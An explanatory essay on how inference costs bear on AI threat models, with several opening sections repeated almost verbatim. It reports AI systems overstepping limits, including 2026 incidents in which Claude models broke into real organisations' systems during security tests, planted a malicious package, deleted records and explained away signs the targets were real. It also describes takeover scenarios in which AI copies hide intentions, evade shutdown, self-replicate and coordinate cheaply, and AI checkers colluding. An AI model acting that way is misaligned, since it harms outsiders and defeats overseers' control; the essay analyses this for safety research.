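# How the price of inference shapes which AI threat models are plausible

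## What it costs to run an AI model, and why threat models depend on it

Inference is the running of a trained AI model to produce an output. Every chatbot answer and every step of an AI agent takes computation, and someone has to pay for the chips and electricity. The price matters to AI safety because it affects how many capable systems will run, who will run them and for what purposes. A threat model is an account of who or what causes a harm, by what steps and with what resources. When the harm comes from AI, those resources include the money to run the system, though authors often leave this unstated. For example, a scenario in which millions of AI workers act together is plausible only if somebody can afford to run them.

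### Training and inference

A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, until its outputs fit a vast body of examples. Training produces a file of weights, and inference runs the model from that file each time it is used. Many people expected AI to follow the economics of ordinary software, with a large initial outlay and almost no cost for each further use, according to *Agents of Change* (Krejsa and von Davier, 2025), a policy paper from Carnegie Mellon University. Inference turned out to be at least as demanding as training, particularly after developers learned that a model answers better when it spends more computation on a question. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split its computing power in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and research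 (including training).

Language models read and write text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, so a 450-word page is about 600 tokens. Providers charge for inference per million tokens.

### What sets the cost of a token

To produce a token, a chip multiplies each active parameter (a weight the model uses for that token) by an input and adds the product to a running total. Each token therefore takes about 2 floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which route each token through only some of their parameters. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion of them for any one token, so each token takes about 64 billion FLOP.

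Chips can do arithmetic faster than they can fetch the numbers to work on. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, sets out the relation for the simplest case, a model on one chip handling short texts. The time to produce the next token, for all the requests on the chip at once, is the longer of these two:

- reading time = bytes per parameter × parameters ÷ memory bandwidth
- arithmetic time = 2 × parameters × batch size ÷ the chip's FLOP per second

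The batch size is the number of requests a chip handles together. Each pass through the weights serves the whole batch, so reading time stays the same as the batch grows, and operators add requests until computation takes as long as reading. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second and reads 3.3 terabytes per second from memory. At two bytes per parameter, the two times are equal at about 300 requests, whatever the size of the model. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, a 70-billion-parameter model would cost a lone user about $24 per million tokens, and users in a full batch about 8 cents.

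Nobody serves a model that cheaply. Erdil assumes that an H100 sustains at most 70% of its advertised arithmetic, which raises the floor to about $0.11. Chips that share a model also lose time passing results to one another, and customers want quick answers, which keeps batches below the ideal size. With these losses included, Erdil estimates that serving Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta (anyone can download its weights), costs $0.70 per million tokens. That means the chips do only about 17% of the work they could. Storing the weights at 4 bits each instead of 16 lowers the cost to $0.23.

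Reading a prompt costs less per token than writing an answer. Chips process all the input tokens in parallel, and Erdil expects them to run at 50% of capacity or more during this stage, but output tokens have to be generated one after another. The difference would justify charging about a third as much for input as for output, which matches OpenAI's past pricing for GPT-4o.

Long contexts make inference more expensive. A model stores intermediate results for every token in its context, in what engineers call the KV cache, and the chip has to read that cache again for each new token. Each user has a separate cache, so batching does not spread the cost of reading it across users, as it does for the weights. For Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, Erdil calculates that a context of 100,000 tokens requires reading 36 gigabytes per new token, which alone costs about $6 per million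 tokens. DeepSeek-V3, whose design compresses the cache, needs about a sixth as much. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) shows the same effect worldwide. If all of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in place at the end of 2025 had run Kimi K2.6, they could have written about 20 billion tokens per second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, and 500 million for requests with 128,000. Agents' requests tend to be near the long end of that range.

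Electricity costs less than the chips, but its supply limits how many chips anyone can run. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates powered the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At an assumed ten cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for one H100 costs 11 cents an hour, compared with a rental price of $2 an hour.

### Price, cost and the completed task

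Inference cost is what the provider spends on chips, power and staff, while inference price is what the customer pays. Outsiders mostly see prices, which vary widely. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* lists rates for 24 September 2026 from $0.50 per million output tokens for xAI's Grok-4.1-Fast to $60 for OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024.

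## What it costs to run an AI model, and why threat models depend on it

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce an output. Every chatbot answer and every step an AI agent takes requires computation, and someone pays for the chips and electricity. The price matters to AI safety because it helps determine how many capable systems will run, who will run them and for what purposes. A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by what steps and with what resources. When the harm comes from AI, the cost of running the system affects the resources required, though threat models often omit it. For example, a scenario in which millions of AI workers act together is plausible only if someone can afford to run them all.

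### Training and inference

A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, until its outputs fit a vast body of examples. Inference is running the trained model, which happens every time someone uses it. *Agents of Change* (Krejsa and von Davier, 2025), a policy paper from Carnegie Mellon University, notes that many people expected AI to follow the economics of ordinary software, with a large upfront cost and almost no cost for each further use. Inference turned out to be at least as demanding as training, particularly after developers learned that a model answers better when it uses more computation on a question. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split its computing power in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and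 research (including training).

Language models read and write text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and providers charge for inference by the million tokens. A 450-word page is about 600 tokens.

### What sets the cost of a token

To produce a token, a chip multiplies each weight in use by an input and adds the product to a running total. A token therefore takes about 2 FLOP (floating-point operations) per active parameter, or weight in use. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which route each token through only part of their weights. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion of them for each token, which takes about 64 billion FLOP.

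Chips can do arithmetic faster than they can fetch the numbers to work on. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, sets out the relation for the simplest case, a model on one chip handling short texts. The time to produce the next token, for all the requests on the chip at once, is the longer of these two:

- reading time = bytes per parameter × parameters ÷ memory bandwidth
- arithmetic time = 2 × parameters × batch size ÷ the chip's FLOP per second

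The batch size is the number of requests that the chip handles together. One pass through the weights serves every request in the batch, so reading time does not depend on batch size, and operators add requests until computation takes as long as reading. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second and reads 3.3 terabytes per second from memory. At two bytes per parameter, the two times are equal at about 300 requests, whatever the size of the model. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, a model of 70 billion parameters would cost a lone user about $24 per million tokens, and each user in a full batch about 8 cents.

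Real serving costs more than that. Erdil assumes that an H100 sustains at most 70% of its advertised arithmetic, which raises the floor to about $0.11. Chips that share a model also lose time passing results to one another, and customers want quick answers, which keeps batches below the ideal size. With these losses included, Erdil's model estimates a cost of $0.70 per million tokens for Llama 3 70B, Meta's open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). At that cost, the chips do only about 17% of the work they could. Storing the weights at 4 bits each instead of 16 lowers the cost to $0.23.

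Processing a prompt costs less per token than generating an answer. Chips can process all the input tokens in parallel, but they have to generate output tokens one after another. Erdil expects chips to run at 50% of capacity or more while processing input. The difference would justify charging about a third as much for input as for output, which matches what OpenAI charged for GPT-4o.

Long contexts make inference more expensive. A model stores intermediate results for every token in its context in the KV cache, and the chip has to read that cache again for each new token. Each request has its own cache, so batching doesn't spread this cost across requests as it does the cost of reading the weights. Erdil calculates that Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model, has to read 36 gigabytes of cache per new token when the context is 100,000 tokens long, and that this reading alone costs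 about $6 per million tokens. DeepSeek-V3, which compresses its cache, needs about a sixth as much.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) shows that longer inputs also reduce output on a world scale. If all the Nvidia Blackwell chips installed at the end of 2025 had run Kimi K2.6, they could have generated about 20 billion tokens per second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, and 500 million for requests with 128,000. Coding agents tend to make the longer kind of request.

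Electricity costs less than the chips, but its supply limits how many chips anyone can run. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates ran the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. At an assumed ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one H100 costs about 11 cents an hour, compared with $2 an hour to rent the chip.

### Price, cost and the completed task

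Inference cost is what the provider spends on chips, power and staff, while inference price is what the customer pays. Outsiders mostly see prices. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lists rates for 24 September 2026 that range from $0.50 per million output tokens for xAI's Grok-4.1-Fast to $60 for OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024. Part of this range comes from differences in margin. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI earns a gross margin of 50% on its GPT models, while Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6, priced at $4, close to cost. On that guess, GPT-5.5, priced at $30, costs OpenAI about $15 to serve. A developer running its own model pays only the cost. So does a thief who has the weights and the chips, though a thief with few requests to batch could have a far higher cost per token.

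Most threat models depend on the price of a completed task, which is the number of tokens an attempt uses times the price per token, divided by the success rate. Token use varies at least as much as price does. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as coding agents on 500 real software problems, four times each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a single question about code, mainly because an agent feeds its whole history back into the model at every step. On the same problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times the tokens of another. Accuracy levelled off above mid-cost runs, and in the expensive runs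 the agents often reopened and re-edited the same files.

List prices also don't reflect how much hidden reasoning a model generates. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that hidden reasoning accounted for a median of 94.7% of spending on generated tokens in runs of reasoning models. *Switchcraft* (2026), which describes a program for choosing among models, gives the example of GPT-5-nano, which has a list price of only 5 cents per million input tokens but generates hidden reasoning that makes each query much more expensive than that price suggests.

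Whether input or output makes up most of an agent's bill depends on how the provider prices each. Bai and colleagues found that input made up most of the bill, even though providers discount text that the model has recently read. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that, at the list prices of the newer Kimi K3, output made up 3.6% of the tokens but 53.6% of the bill for an agent running at low effort.

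When a model can do a task, running it can still cost far less than paying a person. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, estimates that GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. Those tokens cost $1 to $10, while an hour of an engineer's time costs $50 to $100. The cost ratio, which is a task's inference cost divided by what a person would be paid to do it, was then between 1% and 20%.

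### How many copies a cluster can run

A copy is one running instance of a model. The number that a cluster of chips can run at once follows from the arithmetic per token:

N = C × u / (2 × P × r)

Here C is the cluster's peak FLOP per second, u is the share of that peak in use, P is the number of active parameters, and r is the number of tokens each copy produces per second. Copies in the same batch share one set of weights in memory, so a copy is more like a conversation in progress than a separate program.

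For example, a cluster of 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 FLOP per second, with u = 0.3, P = 10^11 and r = 50, can run (3 × 10^19) / 10^13 = 3 million copies, or 30 per chip. The speed (r) is realistic, since Epoch AI found in spot checks in spring 2026 that leading models wrote 30 to 60 tokens per second. The share in use (u) is generous, since Epoch AI assumed between 5% and 30% for OpenAI's chips in 2025. At 5%, the same cluster runs 500,000 copies.

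The count also depends on how much each agent reads. According to Epoch AI's figures, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips running Kimi K2.6 generates about 400,000 tokens per second when each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Generating those tokens uses under 4% of the rack's peak arithmetic capacity, but including the eight tokens the model reads for each one it writes raises the share to about a third. An agent that reads far more than it writes therefore occupies much more of a cluster than r alone would suggest, so the formula gives something near an upper limit on the count of such agents.

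People were already doing this division before agents became common. *Counting AGIs*, a November 2024 post, reports a calculation by Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. He divided the computation used to train GPT-4 by the length of the training run and got 3 × 10^18 FLOP per second. If each copy uses 10^12 FLOP per token and produces ten tokens per second, the chips that trained GPT-4 could run 300,000 copies of it. The method assumes that chips perform as many FLOP per second in inference as in training, which Erdil's 17% makes doubtful. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a leading AI company, made a larger estimate in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He expects the hardware behind a future powerful model to run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

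Converting the number of copies into an equivalent number of human workers adds much more uncertainty. A copy that runs day and night at 50 tokens per second writes 4.3 million tokens a day. Epoch AI estimates that a person thinks the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens per working day, which would make the copy equivalent to 18 people. But its figures for software tasks imply that GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens to match a day's work, which would make the copy equivalent to between half a person and five people. Combining the two approaches, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's chips could run 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, counting only tasks that the model could do.

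### Agents, services and embedded systems

We can know how many copies of a model are running without knowing what kind of system they are. A general agent pursues goals over many steps and across many kinds of task. An AI service performs a requested task, such as translating a document, within limits of time, resources and scope. An embedded system is an AI component inside a device or product, such as the vision software in a car, and often runs without a connection to its maker. The same weights can power an agent or a service, depending on what the operator allows the model to do.

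Arguments about AI risk often conflate three things that vary separately: how many copies of a system exist, how general each copy is, and how far each acts on its own. Speech recognition may run on hundreds of millions of phones, but each copy can only recognize speech. A chatbot can use a very general model and still stop after each reply, while a trading program acts on its own all day within one narrow task.

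Price most directly affects how many copies of a model can run. It also affects autonomy, because an agent working alone uses far more tokens than a chat, so somebody must expect the result to be worth the bill. Its effect on generality is harder to predict. Krejsa and von Davier expect cheap inference to bring many specialised systems, some on people's own devices, but low prices also make a single general model affordable for more jobs.

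The number of copies also differs from the number of distinct systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that if a handful of companies each run a million copies of one to three models, about ten minds end up making almost every decision. A flaw from training would be present in every copy of a model, but a million systems from different makers would not all share it.

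### Four views of the danger

The first of four common views appears in Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which assumes that a human-level system costs far more to train than to run, so its developer could use the training hardware to run several hundred million copies for a year. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) examines the opposite case, in which the best performance takes so much inference that the first human-level systems may cost more than human workers. The other two views start from cheap, limited systems and differ on whether the danger comes from how people use and combine them or from how the systems affect one another.

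| View | Price it assumes | Harm it expects |
|---|---|---|
| One general agent, or many copies of it | Dear to train, cheap to run | AI systems with goals of their own outnumber or outwit people and take control |
| General capability as many bounded services | Low enough per task for specialised systems to do most work, with little saved by using one agent for everything | People misuse powerful services, or join them into agents without adequate checks |
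| The strongest AI is expensive to run | High per task at the best level of performance | A few rich companies or states hold the strongest capabilities and use them on a small number of valuable targets |
| Many cheap systems interacting | So low that companies build AI into most products and decisions | Failures spread from system to system, or people lose control by degrees with no single system at fault |

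## The view that the main danger is one general agent or many copies of it

People who hold this view expect AI systems with their own goals to take control from humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far exceed human abilities. Bostrom asks whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares this to the years when only the United States had nuclear weapons. A state with such a monopoly has a strong incentive to use it before a rival catches up, even if only to force a bloodless regime change.

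The dominant power could be a single program or a large population of copies. The cost of running the first such system mostly determines which is more likely.

### How one project could pull ahead

Bostrom describes the speed of a system's improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled design effort that goes into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first the effort comes from people, but eventually the system contributes more than everyone else combined, a point Bostrom calls the crossover. After that, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one, and if recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential.

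This feedback can turn a modest lead into a decisive one. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover, and three more to reach a level far above all of humanity. With a six-month lead, it would finish three months before its rival reached the crossover. Leads of that length are common. Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop, including the fission bomb and satellite launches, and found gaps of one month to five years.

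Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whom Bostrom quotes, expects an even sharper jump. On a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, a village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point, though people tend to put them at opposite ends. An AI system could therefore look stupid for years and then pass through the whole human range in about a month. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that one project could make this jump alone, because a system able to redesign itself would gain more from its own insights than from trade with the rest of the world.

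Critics doubt that a lead in AI would be worth so much. In the discussion under Katja Grace's 2014 post *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one estimate was that a project with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A commenter called diegocaleiro thought this too strict, because the project could win by overpowering armies or stealing, without matching the whole economy. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that even a 10,000-fold gain would give the project only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought AI was better suited to production than to war, and expected others to seize a dominant firm's assets before the firm could seize theirs. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose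 review of the book was discussed in *Superintelligence 8*, rejects the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power.

AI projects are now much larger than the one in Christiano's calculation. At $2 an hour each, the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would cost about $30 billion a year to rent. A project with that budget would need a thirtieth of the productivity gain he calculated to reach the same share of world output. Expensive AI therefore makes a decisive advantage more plausible in one respect, because fewer projects can compete and each starts with more of the world's resources.

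### One expensive system, or a cheap one copied many times

Bostrom wrote that a system that first ran on a personal computer could be scaled up by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, while one that needed a supercomputer would be far more expensive to multiply. He thought there might well be a "hardware overhang", meaning that when someone wrote the first human-level software, the world would already have enough computers to run vast numbers of copies at great speed. But he also thought the first system might come from a large project with expensive supercomputers, which was one reason he considered a slow transition possible.

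If the first system fills a huge cluster, there is only one copy, and it is hard to hide. A system that occupied a million H100 chips would draw about 1.1 gigawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Its owner could cut the power, and rival states would know where to find it. It also couldn't escape by copying itself, because few other sites could run it. To take control, it would have to outthink everyone watching it. Yudkowsky's version needs much less hardware, because he attributes capability mainly to the system's design. A small team might run such a system unnoticed, perhaps even on home hardware.

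The version of this view that assumes cheap inference doesn't require superhuman intelligence. In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity by outnumbering it. He expects companies to create most of these systems because doing so would be profitable. In his scenario, the systems would behave well while their numbers grew, then look for property where they could run servers safe from shutdown, for instance by recruiting people to rent it for them.

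Karnofsky doesn't think limiting the number of copies would remove the danger. The unused computers would be what the researcher Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder". One AI could break into a few servers, copy itself, and use the money its copies earned to rent more servers. This scenario depends on a low running cost even more than the first one. If a single copy needed a gigawatt, the AI would have to take over an entire data centre to copy itself even once.

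### From a training run to a population

Karnofsky took his numbers from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra that uses the human brain as a yardstick. He offered them in 2022 as a simplified example of what might happen if human-level AI arrived around 2036. The calculation has four steps:

1. Training the first human-level system takes 10^30 FLOP.
2. Running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second.
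3. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds.
4. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this is about 320 million years of running time, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million.

If training took a year, the same chips could run 300 million copies of the model for the following year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. If training took 100 days, the chips could run over a billion copies at once.

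Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it because the model learns from far more text than any one copy will write. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token: 2 to make a prediction, as in inference, and 4 to calculate how to adjust the weights. The computation used to train a model on D tokens could therefore generate about 3D tokens, whatever the model's size.

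Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the same computation could generate 45 trillion. A copy that writes 50 tokens per second produces 1.6 billion a year, so the computation used in training could run about 29,000 copies for a year. Karnofsky's total is about 10,000 times larger. To reach it at the same writing speed, a developer would have to train on about 10,000 times as much data, which is more text than the public web holds. Much of the training would therefore have to be practice, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Developers already train reasoning models this way, though on a far smaller scale.

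Karnofsky's assumption about the compute needed to run such a system has held up better. Kimi K2.6 needs about 3 × 10^12 FLOP per second to write 50 tokens per second, and about 3 × 10^13 if it also reads eight tokens for each one it writes. The higher number is within a factor of four of Karnofsky's, although a system that could do everything a remote worker does might need more. His training figure of 10^30 FLOP is still far beyond what developers can reach. OpenAI would have needed about 60 years to perform that much computation on all the hardware it had at the end of 2025, with its chips running at 30% of their peak.

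Large populations of copies have become possible anyway, because AI companies have bought so many chips for research and for serving customers. At 3 × 10^13 FLOP per second for each copy, OpenAI's hardware at the end of 2025 could run about 17 million copies if the chips worked at 30% of their peak, or 3 million at 5%. But the company already uses those chips, so it would have to stop most of its research and turn customers away to run millions of copies on a single project.

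In *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, Amodei first forecast millions of copies, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He noted that this number matched the size of the clusters that companies were planning for about 2027. Given the figures above, the hardware could plausibly run millions of copies, at least if a company uses all its chips and not just those that trained the model.

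The speed Amodei assumed, 10 to 100 times that of a person, looks somewhat high. He based it on models that took about 20 seconds to write a page, or 30 tokens per second, and leading models in spring 2026 wrote 30 to 60. Epoch AI's estimate of how much people think in a working day works out to about 8 tokens per second. The models are only four to seven times as fast on that estimate, and they often use more tokens than a person would on the same task. The copies formula also implies that running each copy ten times as fast would cut the number of copies to a tenth. Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 and asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses, but that number was part of a thought experiment and he didn't calculate it.

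Karnofsky expects the first population to grow by earning money and renting more hardware, which it can do as long as a copy earns more than it costs. At the cost ratios of 1% to 20% that Epoch AI estimated for software tasks in 2025, a copy paid at human rates would earn enough to run between 5 and 100 copies. Bostrom saw a limit to this growth, because as more people want to run digital workers, they bid up the price of computers until one more copy costs about as much as it earns. A project with no competitors might avoid that and keep buying hardware cheaply, which is another way an early lead could grow.

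### Whether the copies would act together

In his essay, Karnofsky assumes that AI systems coordinate against humanity and asks whether they would win. He doesn't try to show that the copies would cooperate. If the assumption is false, the number of copies matters much less.

Bostrom gives the main argument for expecting copies to act as one. Human organizations waste effort because their members want different things, while duplicates of one program start with the same goals. Such a "copy clan" would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe. Bostrom also imagines a billion copies merging their memories every hour, so that each knows what all the others have learned. Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, makes a related argument about software copies of human brains. He expects cheap copies to diverge after copying, but thinks competition would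 favour groups of related copies whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. A copy loses little by sacrificing itself if another can carry on its work.

Copies of today's language models share weights, but the weights only determine how a model responds to a given context, and each copy has a different context. If one copy negotiates for a buyer and another for the seller, the same weights produce opposing behaviour. Even a selfish goal such as "get a high score on my task" gives two copies different aims, because each has a different task. The copies would behave as a single agent only if training had given them a goal about the world that stayed the same regardless of their instructions or owner.

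Amodei doubts that models have such a goal. He thinks the pessimistic argument wrongly assumes that a model pursues one narrow aim, whereas his company's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from their training text. Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology, goes further and questions whether developers need to build general agents at all. But Amodei doesn't rely on a balance of power between AI systems to keep people safe. Companies use similar training methods, and the cost of training may leave only a few base models, so many systems could go wrong in the same way at the same time, even without communicating.

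Copies would have to communicate to carry out a deliberate plan, and the price of inference affects how they could do so. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it serves users, so copies can't merge memories as Bostrom imagined. They can send one another text, but reading it costs money. Suppose that each of a million copies writes a 1,000-token report every hour and reads everyone else's. Each copy then reads a billion tokens an hour, and at $1 per million tokens the whole population spends $1 billion an hour. A hierarchy costs far less. If groups of 1,000 report to a leader, the leaders report to one chief, and every copy reads the chief's orders, the bill is about $2,000 an hour, or a fifth of a cent per copy. A large population could therefore afford to act together if it took orders from a few central copies.

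Even a united population wouldn't get work done in proportion to its size. *Superintelligence 5*, an earlier post in Grace's series, points out that adding workers helps only when they can do parts of the task at the same time. Ten people searching the internet for one fact will find it only a little sooner than one person would. PhilGoetz, a commenter on the post, estimated that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. On either explanation, a million extra researchers would not produce a million times the results.

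### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. The company described three on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, and found the fourth in August. In each test, Claude had to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

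Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. In its written reasoning, the model acknowledged that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise. An internal research model broke into an outside system and stopped once it concluded the system was real. When researchers reran it from points in the same transcript, it usually carried on. The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

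Anthropic at first thought that these were closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour, but in a longer assessment in September it concluded that the models had acted recklessly and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make the danger to real systems clearer, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. A general agent can therefore do serious harm to outsiders just by pursuing the task it was given. It can also do so cheaply. The longest run lasted about 34 hours, and a copy writing 50 tokens per second for that long would produce about 6 million tokens, which would cost about $180 at $30 per million, plus the cost of input.

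The incidents don't support the idea that copies will work together or try to take power. In each run, one copy worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or pursue a goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

Copies of a model can behave alike without any contact. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs of the same test. Context still made a large difference. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results of one copy's actions without the preceding history, those copies were much more likely to judge that the systems were real. Anthropic also built a simulation in which an agent could find other agents' notes on how to attack the AI company Hugging Face. None of the eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had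 trained to cheat on its tasks did so in 38% of runs.

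## The view that general capability will come as many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argues that companies may be able to get everything they want from a general agent without building one. He expects AI systems to become able to do any task a person can when taken together, though each system does only a limited job. He calls this Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. If he is right, the main dangers come from what people do with the services and how they connect them.

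In a 2019 summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah stresses that every service is bounded. Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translator would need extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would only turn one text into another. Bostrom had argued that AI systems with a wide range of goals would have reason to protect themselves and gather resources. Drexler replies that this holds only for goals that are unlimited in scope and time. A program whose task ends with the current sentence would not do that task any better by continuing to run afterward.

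### General intelligence without a general agent

If AI gradually automates every kind of human work, it will also gradually automate the tasks of AI research, such as designing networks and choosing training data. When Drexler wrote, programs could already search for better network designs and training algorithms, though people still had to decide what the programs searched through. Each advance gives researchers better tools for making the next, so Drexler thinks progress could become as fast as in Bostrom's scenario. The improvement would happen across many separate tools, without any system having to redesign itself.

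The services become general as a group once they include a service that builds new services. Drexler pictures tasks as points in a space where similar tasks lie close together, and each service as a tile that covers part of the space. A request goes to the nearest tile. If it lands in a gap, a system that trains new models fills the gap, so the first use takes extra time, data and computation. Requests unlike any earlier ones go to broader research systems, which are even slower and more expensive. Finding the nearest tile takes very little computation. By 2017 a search algorithm could pick the 100 closest matches out of more than 10 million in milliseconds on one processor, and the retailer Alibaba later used it for billions of products and customers.

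In this view, agents are one kind of product. A self-driving car, for example, plans and acts on its own, but only to drive. Drexler doubts only that progress depends on an agent with open-ended goals. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the idea with him several times, notes a parallel in Thinking Complete's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) with Drexler's work on nanotechnology, where Drexler came to advocate precise manufacturing over machines that copy themselves.

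### What an agent would add

People who expect general agents usually think either that a self-improving system would become one or that an agent would be too valuable not to build. Drexler answers the first point with his account of automated research. On the second, he argues that customers want particular results, such as a proof, a spacecraft design or a car journey, and that services could supply all of them. A single agent that did everything would need the same abilities, plus the machinery for developing new ones, inside a system that engineers couldn't take apart. With separate components, engineers can test each one, reuse those that work and compare rival versions.

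He also argues that developers learn more by pooling experience than by letting each machine learn alone. If N cars send their data to a central developer, the fleet gathers the same experience as a single car in 1/N of the time, and each car bears 1/N of the training cost. Suppose learning to drive takes a billion miles. One car covering 10,000 miles a year would need 100,000 years, but a fleet of 100,000 cars would need one year. Tesla was making about that many cars a year with self-driving hardware. The developer can also test an update before sending it out. A car that learned only from its own trips could never compete, so there is little reason to sell one that rewrites its own software.

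Good enough services would make a general agent easier to build, and Drexler expects someone to build one unless others actively prevent it. He hopes that by then people will have strong security services to contain it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who commented on Shah's summary, asks why there would be time to prepare, since anyone could join the services into an agent as soon as they existed. Shah replies that the agent might not be much more capable than the services around it, and that current methods produce systems that plan over limited periods. Dai answers that if the agent were no more capable, ordinary policing would be enough without special preparation.

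Dai also worries that services that invent new technologies may well arrive before services that help people avoid mistakes, for example by predicting how disruptive a technology will be. Services that help people avoid mistakes have few past examples to learn from and may require general reasoning, while systems that invent the technology can be narrower. Shah accepts that services could arrive in this order.

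### Misuse, accidents and collusion

Bounded services would bring their own dangers. Drexler expects criminals and hostile states to use them, and companies to sell enjoyable but harmful products, such as more addictive games. In one of his examples, a learning system with internet access has the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It could bet on a fall in share prices and then cause one by planting false news or crashing a power grid, even if every service it used worked as its maker intended.

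Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), connects this to Paul Christiano's concern that AI will probably be better at goals that are easy to measure, such as clicks or profit, than at vague ones, such as giving a site's users real value. Services could therefore strengthen the worst incentives in an economy even if nobody set out to do harm. Drexler adds that linked services might start to behave like an agent without anyone having designed them to, and that researchers need to study when this would happen.

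Drexler also proposes using AI systems to check one another, including systems that nobody fully trusts. The usual objection is that they would collude. He answers that collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that share a history, interact repeatedly and can see what the others do, and that developers can avoid these conditions. They can have several systems with different training propose answers and others look for faults, giving each only the information it needs. If no system keeps a memory from one problem to the next, none can reward another later for staying silent. The deception fails if even one critic reports a false answer.

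With four proposers and four critics, inference for this arrangement would cost about eight times as much as for one system, which is easier to accept when a task costs a few cents. The larger difficulty is finding systems that differ enough, since copies of one model share its faults and there are few base models to choose from.

### How many brains a machine is worth

The last chapter of Drexler's study estimates how much computation human-level work requires. He takes a machine that performs 10^15 FLOP per second, or 1 PFLOP/s. Nvidia sold one in 2017 for about $150,000. He then asks how its capacity compares with that of a human brain. To avoid comparing synapses with transistors, he looks for narrow tasks that both machines and brains perform, and works out two fractions for each task:

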